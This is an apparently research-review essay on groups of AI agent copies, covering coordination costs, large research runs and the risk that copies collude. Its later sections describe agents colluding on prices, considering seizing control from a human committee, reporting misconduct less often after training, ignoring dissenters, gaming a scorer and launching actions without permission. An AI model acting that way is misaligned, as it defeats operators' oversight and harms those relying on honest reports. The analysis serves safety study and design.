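The models in these experiments had not been trained for the particular groups they joined. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work with copies of itself. One copy acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight others as specialists, each with its own role and context. The copies share files and a message board, and each chooses whether to receive a channel's posts in full, as snippets or not at all. They can also send private messages and read one another's entire working record.

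Zarov and colleagues trained the model with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Every copy in a group received the same reward, based on the group's total result, with no attempt to credit copies individually. A deadline, which rose from two hours to just over five during training, encouraged parallel work. The training also penalised the model for hiring fewer specialists than the budget allowed, so the number of copies it hired is not evidence that it needed them.

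During training, the share of groups in which one copy reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. In one mathematics task, a copy hired as a critic found a counterexample to a step in a teammate's proof. The group submitted a different proof and received full marks. In software projects, the chief executive increasingly hired a lead engineer, who wrote most of the central code while others tested and extended it.

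Zarov and colleagues also made both of the comparisons that a fair test needs. In one, a single copy had to keep working until it had written as much as the eight-specialist group. In the other, eight isolated copies each attempted the whole task and another copy chose the best attempt. These are the scores on six of the 18 benchmarks, in per cent:

| Task | One copy | Up to 2 specialists | Up to 4 | Up to 8 | One copy, thinking longer | Eight isolated copies |
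|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs (IMO-ProofBench-Advanced) | 23.8 | 43.7 | 45.2 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4 | 30.3 | 34.2 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| Research reports (DRACO) | 50.5 | 55.2 | 56.2 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 50.4 |
| Finding obscure facts (BrowseComp) | 19.3 | 29.3 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Pro) | 27.5 | 35.3 | 29.4 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 |
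| Terminal commands (Terminal-Bench) | 48.3 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |

On the olympiad proofs, the largest group scored 39.0%, compared with 23.8% for one copy. But a single copy that wrote as much as the whole group scored 38.8%, and capping the group at four specialists would have raised its score to 45.2%. Across the 11 benchmarks where the largest group beat one copy, letting one copy think longer produced about four fifths of the gain.

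On average across 14 benchmarks, the isolated copies scored less than a point below the group. They did worse on tasks where copies had to divide a job or combine their findings, such as professional work and research reports, but better where one lucky attempt was enough and the selector could recognize it, such as finding obscure facts.

The group's clearest advantage was speed. It reached similar scores in about a third of the time taken by the single copy that thought longer. On the olympiad proofs, it took 48 minutes per problem instead of 132. The isolated copies took about 1.8 times as long as the group, because each did the whole task and the selector had to wait for the slowest copy, then read all eight attempts. Zarov and colleagues calculated these times from logs, assuming that each copy writes 50 tokens a second and never waits for hardware. A developer short of computing power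 would see a smaller advantage.

### How much time coordination takes

To see how the cost of talking depends on the network shape, suppose each channel takes up a fraction *c* of the time of each of the two copies that use it. If all *n* copies talk to one another, each has *n* − 1 channels and spends this share of its time on them:

*c*(*n* − 1)

In a reporting tree, every copy except the one at the top reports to a single superior, so there are only *n* − 1 channels in the whole group. Each channel takes time at both ends, which makes 2*c*(*n* − 1) in total. Averaged over *n* copies, the share is

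2*c*(*n* − 1)/*n*

The all-to-all share keeps growing with the group, but the tree's share never exceeds 2*c*. The tree's share is an average, so a copy with many others reporting to it can still be overloaded.

Zarov and colleagues found that coordination on long software and trading tasks took 12% of working time with a budget of one specialist, 27% with four and 30% with eight. The tree formula fits these results well with *c* at about 0.16, which implies that coordination would never take more than 32% of working time, however large the group. The all-to-all formula fits badly even with its best value of *c*, about 0.05, which would leave a group of 22 no time for work.

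By the end of training, specialists in the larger groups spent about 12% of their time coordinating directly with one another and at most 3% with the chief executive, so messages did not mostly go up and down a hierarchy, although the good fit might suggest they did. A rule that allowed contact only with a coordinator would therefore have removed most of the direct contact these groups used. The fit also depends on counting the use of shared documents, about two fifths of the measured time, as coordination.

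Messages can save time as well as cost it. Zarov and colleagues add both effects to Amdahl's law. With *s* again as the fraction of the job that must run in sequence, a group needs this fraction of the time that one copy would take:

*s* + (1 − *s*)/(*nwu*) + *d*

Here *w* is the share of time the copies spend on the task itself, *u* is the share of their parallel work that is useful, and *d* is the delay from copies waiting for one another. Talking lowers *w* and may raise *d*, but it can raise *u* by preventing duplicated work.

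An invented example shows how this works. Suppose nine copies take on a job of which a tenth must run in sequence:

| How the copies work | *w* | *u* | *d* | Speed compared with one copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They talk and divide the work themselves | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 3.0 times |
| They work in isolation and duplicate a lot | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 2.3 times |
| They work in isolation on parts divided well in advance | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 4.4 times |

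With these numbers, a ban on messages slows the work if nobody has divided it, but speeds it up if somebody has divided it well. But researchers often can't tell how to divide a problem until they have worked on it for a while.

Zarov and colleagues also measured how output grew with the number of specialists, *N*. Lines of code grew as *N*^0.41, so eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much code as one. The text in shared channels grew as *N*^1.55, so eight specialists wrote about 25 times as much of it as one. An auditor of the larger group would therefore have roughly ten times as much channel text to read per line of code.

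The figure for code is easy to misread because lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, and many of the tasks had a fixed target, such as rewriting an existing program in another language, which leaves little for extra copies to add. On open-ended tasks the exponent was 0.66, compared with 0.31 on tasks with a fixed answer or specification. *N* also leaves out the chief executive, so even if output were exactly proportional to the size of the whole group, a curve fitted to *N* would have an exponent of about 0.73. Zarov and colleagues acknowledge that a range of one to eight is too narrow to establish a scaling law.

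### Why the results conflict

The experiments disagree most about isolated copies. In web research, Kim and colleagues found that independent agents did 35% worse than a single agent. Zarov and colleagues found that isolated copies scored 35.8% on a similar benchmark, far above the single copy's 19.3%. Much of the difference probably comes from how the experiments collected the answers. Kim and colleagues joined the agents' outputs with no comparison or vote, whereas Zarov and colleagues used a selector that read every attempt and chose one. Kim and colleagues also split a fixed budget among their agents. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against pooling unchecked work on a tight budget than against isolation itself.

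Training might explain why Avalon-M1 gained from working in a group when two other models did not. With eight specialists, its scores rose by an average of 3.6 percentage points across 16 benchmarks. In the same system, Nemotron 3 Super, built on the same base model, lost 2.7 points, and Inkling Small lost 5.2. Neither of those two models had been trained with the system's tools. About 90% of Avalon-M1's training tokens went to group work, so it may have been unusually weak on its own. Zarov and colleagues did not train a matching model to work alone, which would have settled the question.

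Discussion may help most when a model is good enough to use other agents' messages but not so good that it can already do the task alone. This would explain why Li and colleagues found that weak models couldn't benefit from discussion, while Kim and colleagues found that strong single agents had little to gain. Avalon-M1's scores loosely fit the second condition. On the eight benchmarks where one copy scored below 45%, the largest group gained an average of 5.4 points, compared with 1.8 on the other eight. But its score on one mathematics contest rose from 91% to 99%, so 45% is not a firm boundary.

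Stronger models can keep benefiting as groups grow beyond a small size. Anthropic tested teams of one to a hundred agents on 24-hour tasks with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model than those in the other studies. Zarov and colleagues report that scores kept rising with team size, though by less and less. The best group size in an experiment with older models is therefore a poor guide to where a cap would start to reduce what a current model can do.

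The type of task explains more of the differences in results than any other factor. In both Kim and colleagues' tests and Avalon-M1's, groups gained most on work with separable parts, such as financial analysis and professional reports. They gained little or did worse when each step depended on the last, or when several copies had to edit the same code. Alignment research includes both kinds of work. Reviewing a hundred earlier methods is easy to divide among copies, but finding the fault in one training run may not be.

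### Better results or the same results sooner

Limiting messages between copies prevents some results if the messages make the group more able, but only delays results if they just make it quicker. For most of Avalon-M1's tasks, the main loss would be time, since one copy with a larger budget recovered most of the gain. The same was true of EdgeBench, a set of research and engineering problems that run for up to 12 hours. Groups with up to two and up to four specialists overtook the single copy after about 24 minutes but finished only 0.7 and 1.3 points ahead, respectively. The group with up to eight finished slightly behind the single copy.

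A developer who wants to limit messages can therefore run one copy for longer or several in isolation, and the better choice depends on the task. In professional work, one copy that thought for longer recovered about three quarters of the group's gain, while eight isolated copies recovered a quarter. When the task was to find obscure facts, the isolated copies did better than the group, and longer thinking hardly helped.

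If messages between copies only speed up a dangerous project, limiting them delays the project and gives the developer more time to notice it, but the copies could still finish. A limit would do more against a plan that needs several copies to act at the same moment, because they can't make up for a missing message by working longer. Copies that think alike might still pick the same moment without communicating, though.

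## What have large groups of copies achieved in real research?

Most groups in the controlled experiments had fewer than ten copies. In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic used far larger groups on real research problems. The companies mainly wanted results, so they seldom ran comparisons to measure how much the extra copies or the messages contributed. Their accounts still give some idea of what these groups needed.

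### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether these equations allow a fluid that starts out smooth to reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how the company's agents proved that they do, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

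The effort began on 1 September with an internal model that was still in training. OpenAI set groups of agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem and several easier ones. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message other members of their own group. Some groups tried to prove that the fluid always stays smooth, and others that it can break down.

Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems in about 50 hours, showing that a fluid without viscosity, which obeys the simpler Euler equations, can break down even with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Staff also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on in new prompts. The group that succeeded had this help and about 10,000 agents running at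 once. It finished 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem. They wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message they sent, so unless the messages were very long, most of their output went into their own work. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, each sent about three messages an hour, or nearer seven if the group only reached full size after the Euler result. Even at three messages an hour per agent, the group sent about 30,000 an hour, so no agent could have followed more than a small part of the discussion.

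The Euler result took about 5,000 agent-hours, less than a hundredth as many as the Navier–Stokes result. But Navier–Stokes was a harder problem, and its agents had the Euler solution and, later, a better-trained version of the model, so the difference doesn't show how much the larger group helped. OpenAI reports no attempt by a single agent, or by a large group that couldn't exchange messages, so it is unknown how much of the result was due to the number of agents or to their messaging.

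The agents also built on human work. According to Quanta Magazine, the approach goes back to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had shown how to produce a breakdown by combining infinitely many well-behaved solutions. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with various AI models, had a computer-checked proof of a related Euler result by 22 August. So at least some related results didn't need 10,000 agents, although the pair had not solved the Millennium problem.

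A much smaller group made progress on the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved, which says that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. Anthropic asked Claude to attempt the problem. After trying 650 ideas without success, Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which reviewed one another's work. They raised the known minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. The whole attempt used 31 million output tokens, about 1/4,000 of the Navier–Stokes total.

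### Dividing a proof in advance

Some large projects depend more on a shared plan than on discussion. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in eleven days. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* puts the number of agents at "dozens", and Anthropic says they produced about six billion tokens. Mathematicians had known the proof since the 1990s, so the agents could follow it, though they had to fill in a huge number of details.

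Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how the Prove2Me platform let AI copies work in parallel. The platform splits the theorem into smaller statements and records how they depend on each other. A copy can prove one statement by assuming the statements it depends on, even if nobody has proved those yet. This turns a long chain of reasoning, which one copy would normally work through in order, into thousands of separate jobs. The final proof used 29,511 theorems.

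The agents also corrected each other. They usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones. On the third day, one agent pointed out that another's planned argument relied on a false claim, and the other agent dropped the argument.

Columbia University's DAPLab reports that early attempts without Prove2Me failed because agents lost track of dependencies and repeated each other's work. This suggests that losing a shared record can stop a large project, not just slow it down.

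Even with the platform, the agents duplicated a lot of work. By Claude's own later assessment, about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word, and more than 300 files contain the same basic lemma. Claude attributed this to agents proving each statement in isolation. The repetition made the proof longer and harder to maintain, but not incorrect.

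This method works only if someone knows or can guess the intermediate statements, and finding them is often most of the work in open research.

### Searching for flaws and building a game

Searching software for security flaws is easy to divide, because finding one flaw seldom depends on finding another. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and the same instruction to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new. For comparison, other agents searched assigned sections of the code without communicating with one another.

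Agents running the model Mythos Preview found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens when they shared a forum, and 21 using 6.5 million when they worked separately. That is about ten per million tokens with the forum and three without it. But roughly half of the vulnerabilities the forum group found were outside the core directories where the separate agents had to look. Anthropic judges that the two methods used a comparable number of tokens per vulnerability in the core directories.

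Much of the group's advantage may therefore have come from its freedom to search where flaws were easiest to find. A developer could give the same freedom to agents that can't talk to each other, though they might all search the same places, and Anthropic did not test this. The choice of model also made a large difference, since a group of Opus 4.8 agents with a forum found only 41 vulnerabilities.

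Only 12 vulnerabilities turned up in both searches, which gives a rough idea of how many remained. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate an animal population from the overlap between two catches. If the group found about 133 flaws in the core directories, and 12 of the separate agents' 21 were among them, the total would be about

133 × 21 / 12 ≈ 233

The two searches together found about 142 of these flaws, or three fifths. The estimate assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, but some are harder, so the true total is probably higher. The group was also still finding flaws at a roughly constant rate. In a search like this, a cap on copies would reduce the number of flaws found per day almost in proportion, while a ban on messages might reduce it much less.

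Anthropic saw different problems when agents had to build one thing together. Groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours making a text-based fantasy game. Each agent could propose changes to the shared code, but a change only took effect once an agent merged it into the main version. Larger groups merged a smaller share of their proposals, and the drop was steep for the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents made 876 proposals and Opus 4.6 agents made 980, but they merged few of them because the changes often conflicted and the agents gave up on them.

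Copies of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their proposals, but mainly because they avoided one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a lot of shared code. Assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference. All the games were poor, so merging more changes did not produce a better game.

For the older models, a cap well below 80 might have reduced wasted work with little loss of useful work. The loss would probably be greater with the newer models, so a developer would have to test the cap again with each new model.

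### Copies that do alignment research

The published runs in alignment research are much smaller. Wen and colleagues used nine copies to study how a weak model can supervise a strong one. A method scored 0 if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it did as well as a model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. The copies reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without separate starting directions, the copies reached almost three times the human score, or a little under 0.7.

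Wen and colleagues tried several ways for copies to share findings, but did not run copies that were unable to share. In preliminary tests, the copies did best when every finding went straight into each copy's own files. They did worse when they had to search a remote database, because they could only find what they thought to look for. Copies that are allowed to request particular findings but not browse may therefore miss some useful connections.

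They also tried having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance to divide the work in more detail. This worked much worse than giving vague directions. The ideas clustered around a few approaches, and many that sounded good failed in practice. A developer who bans messages between copies has to divide the work before it starts, so this result suggests assigning each copy a broad area and letting it choose its own experiments.

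The high score also overstates what the copies achieved. They could submit answers as often as they liked, and some found the correct answer to a question by changing one prediction and seeing whether the score rose. On tasks the copies had not seen, their best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. But the method brought no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system.

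*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* reports a test of removing the shared forum and leaderboard. Five copies looked for ways to make a small model less sycophantic, meaning less ready to agree with a user's false beliefs. Their best method closed 23.3% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score when they had the forum and leaderboard, and 17.1% when they did not.

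That difference is weak evidence. The result also rose, from 23.3% to 29.4%, when the copies lost internet access but kept a prepared survey of earlier research. It would be odd if losing the internet really helped as much as the forum did. Each figure comes from one run, and repeated runs of the same set-up differed by more than these gaps.

Other automated research gives some support to the idea that sharing results helps. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes a system for machine-learning research that used its attempts less efficiently when parallel agents started from scratch instead of building on a shared pool of solutions. In a test in *AutoScientists* (2026), six agents worked without sharing information. Five found the same first improvement within two experiments, and the duplicates used about a third of the budget. Later the agents found different improvements but couldn't combine them. A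 shared list of results and failed ideas could have prevented much of this waste without any conversation between the agents.

Sharing can also make copies converge too soon. In the study of alignment failures, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy used the same basic approach. The researchers then gave each of five copies a different human idea for resisting jailbreaks. The copies started with more variety but lost it within about 20 attempts and did no better than copies without human ideas. This conflicts with the gain Wen and colleagues saw from separate directions. One possible reason is that copies soon abandon their own ideas for whatever is winning when they can see a leaderboard.

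On all ten alignment failures, the copies' top method improved on the original model, including on a test the copies had not seen. Human researchers submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the copies beat the best human idea on each. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea and could not revise it after seeing a score, while the copies' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

Choosing the best of many noisy scores makes a method look better than it is. If the scores of 150 equally good methods differed only by chance, the top score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and with 1,500 methods it would be about 3.3. A larger group of copies can therefore appear to make progress by chance alone, so its best-scoring method needs a fresh test at the end.

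A computer could calculate the scores for all these problems, but it can't calculate the estimate of scheming that *Automated alignment is harder than you think* calls for.

### What each limit would have cost

To estimate the cost of a cap, suppose that fewer copies could do the same work by running for longer:

| Run | Copies used | Time taken | Cap of 1,000 | Cap of 100 | Cap of 10 | One copy |
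|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | About 10,000 | 88 hours | 5 weeks | 1 year | 10 years | 100 years |
| Euler | Nearly 100 | 50 hours | No change | No change | 3 weeks | 7 months |
| Weak-to-strong supervision | 9 | 5 days | No change | No change | No change | 33 days |
| One alignment failure | 5 | Up to 48 hours | No change | No change | No change | Up to 10 days |

The Navier–Stokes times are overestimates if the group was smaller at the start or many of its agents duplicated each other's work, and underestimates if the problem needed many different ideas at once. Even so, the table suggests that a cap of 100 would have badly hindered the largest mathematics run but not affected the alignment runs.

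Larger groups might do more alignment research, but they would also need more hardware. In two week-long runs that tackled ten alignment failures together, each of the twelve copies had eight H100 processors. At that rate, a thousand copies would need 8,000. For experiments like these, the supply of processors may limit the size of the group before a copy cap does.

A cap would most hinder searches where many attempts help and a computer can check the results, such as work on open problems in mathematics and searches for software flaws. Alignment research that people have to judge would be affected least, because checking is the bottleneck there.

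Limits on messages would do the most harm to projects with many connected parts, such as the Fermat proof or a large piece of software. But the Fermat agents relied heavily on a shared record of statements and proofs, so a developer might be able to keep that record while restricting free conversation. Scored alignment experiments probably fall in between, since a shared list of results prevents repetition but may also draw every copy towards the same idea.

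In the Navier–Stokes run, OpenAI let agents talk freely within their groups, while its staff controlled the prompts that carried insights between groups. As a compromise, a developer could use the same arrangement with much smaller groups, though nobody knows whether groups of 100 could have found the proof.

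## Does the risk of collusion rise with the number of copies?

A larger group has more members who could help deceive its operators, but also more who could reveal the deception. Which effect is stronger depends on how the copies come to act together. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) distinguishes explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, in which they only watch and match one another's moves. Copies can also make the same mistake without cooperating, because they share the same flaw.

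Suppose a hundred copies all approve a faulty safety test. They may have agreed to, which is deliberate collusion. Each may have learned that approving the others' work gets its own work approved, which is tacit coordination. Or they may all have missed the fault, which is correlated error. The developer sees a hundred approvals in all three cases, but a cap on copies or messages would affect each one differently.

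### Why a large cartel is hard to hold together

Economists have a simple model of why numbers work against collusion. Suppose *N* firms sell the same product and agree to keep its price high, which earns them a total profit of *π* per round to share equally. Any firm can undercut the others slightly and take the whole profit for one round. The others then cut their prices for good, and nobody makes a profit again. If a dollar in the next round is worth *δ* dollars now, staying in the cartel is worth

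(*π*/*N*)(1 + *δ* + *δ*² + …) = *π* / (*N*(1 − *δ*))

Cheating is worth *π*, so the cartel holds only if

*δ* ≥ (*N* − 1)/*N*

Three firms need a *δ* of at least 0.67, eight firms need 0.875, and 10,000 firms need 0.9999. If firms discount the future only because the game might end, *N* firms must expect it to last at least *N* rounds. Laboratory experiments with people have also found that collusion is harder with more firms, according to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a study of pricing by language models.

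A conspiracy can also fail because one of the copies reports it. If each copy independently reports with probability *q*, the chance that all *N* copies stay silent is (1 − *q*)ᴺ. When *q* is 0.01, a group of 100 stays silent 37% of the time, but a group of 1,000 does so only about once in 23,000 attempts. So a developer who fears deliberate collusion might want more copies, provided that each one learns of the plan and can report it to a person.

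### Why copies may be an exception

Both results assume that the members have separate interests and make separate decisions. Firms are tempted to cheat because they have to split the profit. If copies all want the same outcome, such as keeping their shared weights from being retrained, each copy benefits fully from success and may have nothing to gain by cheating.

Even copies with separate interests may find cheating pointless if they think alike, because a copy that decides to undercut the others can expect them to undercut it in the same round. Say this happens with probability *c*, in which case each gets only its usual share before the price war begins. Cheating is then worth *π*(*c*/*N* + 1 − *c*), and the cartel holds if

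*δ* ≥ 1 − 1 / (*c* + *N*(1 − *c*))

With *c* = 0.9, eight copies need a *δ* of only 0.41, the same as a cartel of 1.7 members, and 10,000 copies need the same *δ* as a cartel of about 1,000. This holds only if a copy treats its own choice as evidence of what the others will choose. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent should do that, and a copy that takes the others' choices as fixed would still cheat.

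Similarity does more damage to the reporting argument. Suppose that with probability *c* all the copies respond identically, and otherwise they decide independently. The chance of silence becomes

*c*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *c*)(1 − *q*)ᴺ

The second term disappears as *N* grows, but the first doesn't depend on *N* at all. With *q* = 0.01:

| Copies | Silence if *c* = 0 | If *c* = 0.1 | If *c* = 0.5 | If *c* = 0.9 |
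|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 95% | 98% |
| 100 | 37% | 43% | 68% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 10% | 50% | 89% |
| 10,000 | nearly 0% | 10% | 50% | 89% |

*c* is high when the situation leads every copy to the same decision, for instance because the plan looks harmless to any copy of that model. This resembles the mathematics problems that no copy could solve, where extra attempts didn't help. Shared habits alone don't make *c* high, since *c* is zero if every copy has a 1% chance of reporting, independently of the others.

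When *c* is high, making each copy more willing to report helps much more than adding copies. With 1,000 copies and *c* = 0.9, raising *q* from 0.01 to 0.5 cuts the chance of silence from 89% to 45%. Idowu and colleagues suggest borrowing the leniency schemes that competition authorities use, in which the first member of a cartel to confess escapes punishment. Among people, this starts a race to confess. Copies that decide alike may all confess or all stay silent, but a reward could still make them more likely to confess.

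### Designing a group that cannot conspire

The researcher Eric Drexler disputes the common assumption that very capable AI systems would inevitably collude. Collusion is easiest when there are few participants, when they are similar and communicate freely, and when a plan can succeed without everyone's help. A developer can make collusion harder by using many different systems, limiting communication between them, and assigning some to find fault with the others. Varied proposals and independent critics also improve the answers.

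Drexler claims only that some arrangements resist collusion. One objection is that if systems far cleverer than their designers would all gain by cooperating, they would probably find a way to do so that the designers hadn't considered. Another is that a copy may have no reason to betray another copy, and nobody knows how to train a model to treat its copies as strangers.

Drexler agreed that copies need special care and that a developer should sometimes treat any number of them as one source of information. But some limits can work even on copies. They can't coordinate on new information if they can't pass it on, and they will struggle to act at the same moment without a shared clock. An auditor can also restart a copy from a saved state and test it in many different situations. These points support restricting communication channels and adding a different model as a critic, but they give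 little reason to think that 10,000 copies of one model are safer than 100.

The risk also depends on how many copies a plan needs, because a large group may contain enough willing copies even if most would refuse. Suppose a plan needs five copies and each copy independently has a 1% chance of being willing. The chance of finding at least five willing copies is 0.3% in a group of 100 and 97% in a group of 1,000.

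Those five still have to find one another. If a willing copy approaches others at random, it has to approach about 400 to find four partners. If each unwilling copy has a 1% chance of reporting the approach, the chance that none of them does is only about 2%. A channel that only willing copies are likely to find would remove most of that risk. So deliberate collusion can become more or less likely as a group grows, depending on whether the conspirators can find each other without alerting the rest.

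### Raising prices without an agreement

The best evidence on tacit coordination comes from pricing games, in which researchers can measure collusion by how far prices rise above the competitive level. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the number of sellers directly. Each seller was a copy of a small open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, with instructions to maximise its profit over the long run. The copies could see one another's past prices but couldn't exchange messages. For each group size, the researchers ran ten games of up to 1,000 rounds:

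| Sellers | Price above the competitive level | Average rounds before collusion became stable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 195 |
| 3 | 36% | 208 |
| 4 | 11% | 542 |
| 5 | 3% | Never within 1,000 |

The cartel model predicts this pattern, apart from the rise at three sellers, but the reason may be different. The instructions set *δ* at 0.95, which by the simple formula is enough to sustain a cartel of up to 20 firms. The formula is only a rough guide because the sellers' products were not identical. Still, five sellers probably had good reason to collude and failed because they couldn't agree on a price. Their written reasoning fits this explanation. Sellers in groups of three confidently matched one another at $2.00, while those in groups of five wrote about the danger of being undercut.

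If the difficulty lies in reaching an agreement, letting the agents communicate should remove it, and Anthropic found that it did. In a similar game with three to eight agents, each trying to maximise its own profit, those with a private channel began to collude almost at once. By the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. In the first round, one agent argued that a price war would only hurt everyone's margin and offered to coordinate who would cover which part of the market.

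The agents also colluded without the channel, through the public listings board. Anthropic gives one result for the whole range of group sizes, so it's unclear whether colluding this way was harder for eight agents than for three. Other studies also suggest that five sellers is not a strict limit. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five firms run by GPT-4 chose how much to produce rather than what to charge, and average prices were 12% to 32% above the competitive level. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) compares games with two and three sellers. For all three frontier models it covers, adding the third seller weakened collusion but didn't end it.

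Tacit coordination seems to get harder as a group grows, but the size at which it fails depends on the model and on how much of one another's behaviour the copies can see. In a research group, for example, a public record of who approved whose work might let copies return favours without exchanging private messages.

Keppo and colleagues also tested whether variety among the sellers reduces collusion. When they replaced one seller with a much simpler learning program, prices stayed within 2% to 8% of the competitive level. But a smaller language model from the same family colluded almost as well as an identical copy, with prices 21% above the competitive level. The larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. If this carries over to research, a smaller model from the same family may be a poor independent checker.

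A plain instruction can also make a large difference. Two copies of GPT-5-mini charged 57% more than the competitive price, but when Keppo and colleagues told them to avoid collusion, they charged 29% less. This is encouraging for models that follow their instructions, but a developer who fears collusion may not be able to rely on the models to do so.

### Refusing to take part, and telling someone

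The reporting model depends on *q*. Zarov and colleagues measured how reporting changed as they trained Avalon-M1 to work in groups. They ran each scenario 30 times at each of ten points in training, from step 50 to step 200. They based the scenarios on the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents coordinated and none of them alerted a person.

In one scenario, eight agents could take control from a human committee. None of the 2,400 agents did, although most considered it. At step 50, at least one agent in every run raised a concern with an independent inspector. From step 100 onwards, agents reported to the inspector or the committee in at most 7% of runs.

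In another scenario, the researchers planted agents that urged the rest to join a cyberattack. The other agents again refused, but the share of runs in which one of them told the evaluations team fell from 77% to zero. In the last scenario, at least 99% of engineers refused to sign a doctored safety report. The share who also told the regulator fell from 68% to under 40%, then recovered and was 53% at the end of training.

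In the takeover runs, at least one of the eight agents reported 7% of the time. If the agents decided independently, as the reporting model assumes, each had about a 0.9% chance of reporting, and at least one agent in a group of 100 would report in about 60% of runs. But if the agents stayed silent for a common reason, a larger group might not report any more often.

Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting fell because training rewarded the group's results and never rewarded telling an outsider. Their tests can't confirm this, and they cite similar declines in agents working alone, so the group setting may not be the cause. They also didn't vary the number of agents. The results show that agents can keep refusing to cause harm while reporting it less often, so a test that only checks for refusal would miss the change.

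Another of their experiments suggests that training for group work doesn't necessarily make agents better at conspiring. Eight agents played a stag hunt, a game in which a risky joint choice pays off only if enough players make it, in this case six. The share of agents choosing the joint option fell from 98% to 56% during training, and they increasingly justified the safe option by their uncertainty about the others. A conspiracy that needs most of its members to take a risk together would face the same problem.

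### When the members are better than the group

The reporting model also assumes that one dissenter is enough. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that a group can work around its dissenters. They tested single agents and groups of agents with different roles on 12 tasks that each set a business goal against an ethical one. In ten tasks the agents acted as consultants, with briefs based on cases in which US regulators had punished companies. In the other two they wrote software, such as a news recommender that could win more views by promoting false stories.

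Groups of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better on the business goals and worse on ethics than a single copy of the same model. On the consulting tasks, the gap in ethics was 2.92 points on a seven-point scale. Single agents refused more often, but the gap was still 2.27 points after the researchers excluded refusals. People who rated a sample of the proposals also found the groups' proposals less ethical.

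The agents didn't need to conspire for this to happen. A manager split the job into parts, and an agent working on financial projections or a web search rarely thought about the ethics of the whole plan. When some consultants raised concerns by email, the others ignored those consultants and then stopped including them. In one software run, an agent devised a way to maximise misinformation and asked a colleague for approval. The colleague had written a more balanced method itself but approved the plan without comment.

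A group can contain several honest copies and still produce a harmful result, unless those copies can stop the work or reach someone outside the group. Shen and colleagues tried 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents and different lines of communication. Neither the number of agents nor the lines of communication made much difference to the gap, so a smaller cap within that range would probably not have helped.

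A newer model, Opus 4.5, helped more. It nearly eliminated the gap in consulting and in a medical task, but the gap in the news task was as large as before. The GPT models tested showed no consistent gap. The effect is real but varies by model, so developers have to test for it in each new one.

Groups can also become harder to stop even when every member is willing to be stopped. AI safety researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows mathematically that corrigible agents can form an incorrigible group. In its example, two agents each control an advertising campaign and can launch it, scrap it or ask a manager who sometimes makes mistakes. Each agent believes that its own campaign will probably make money and that the other agent's campaign will probably lose money.

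If the other campaign is off, each agent prefers to ask permission, with an expected payoff of 0.49 compared with 0.48 for launching without it. But if the other agent is going to launch, an agent that asks risks having the manager run only the other campaign. Asking is then worth −0.18 and launching −0.10, so both agents launch without permission. They haven't communicated, and neither objects to oversight itself.

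The margin in this example is very thin, but Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure under many other rules for combining the agents' results. The failure does not occur when the payoffs from the agents' actions simply add up, however many agents there are. Independent research projects should therefore be safer in this respect than projects that compete for the same processors or for a place in the same model. Even copies of one model could hold opposing beliefs in such a competition, because each has spent its session on a different project.

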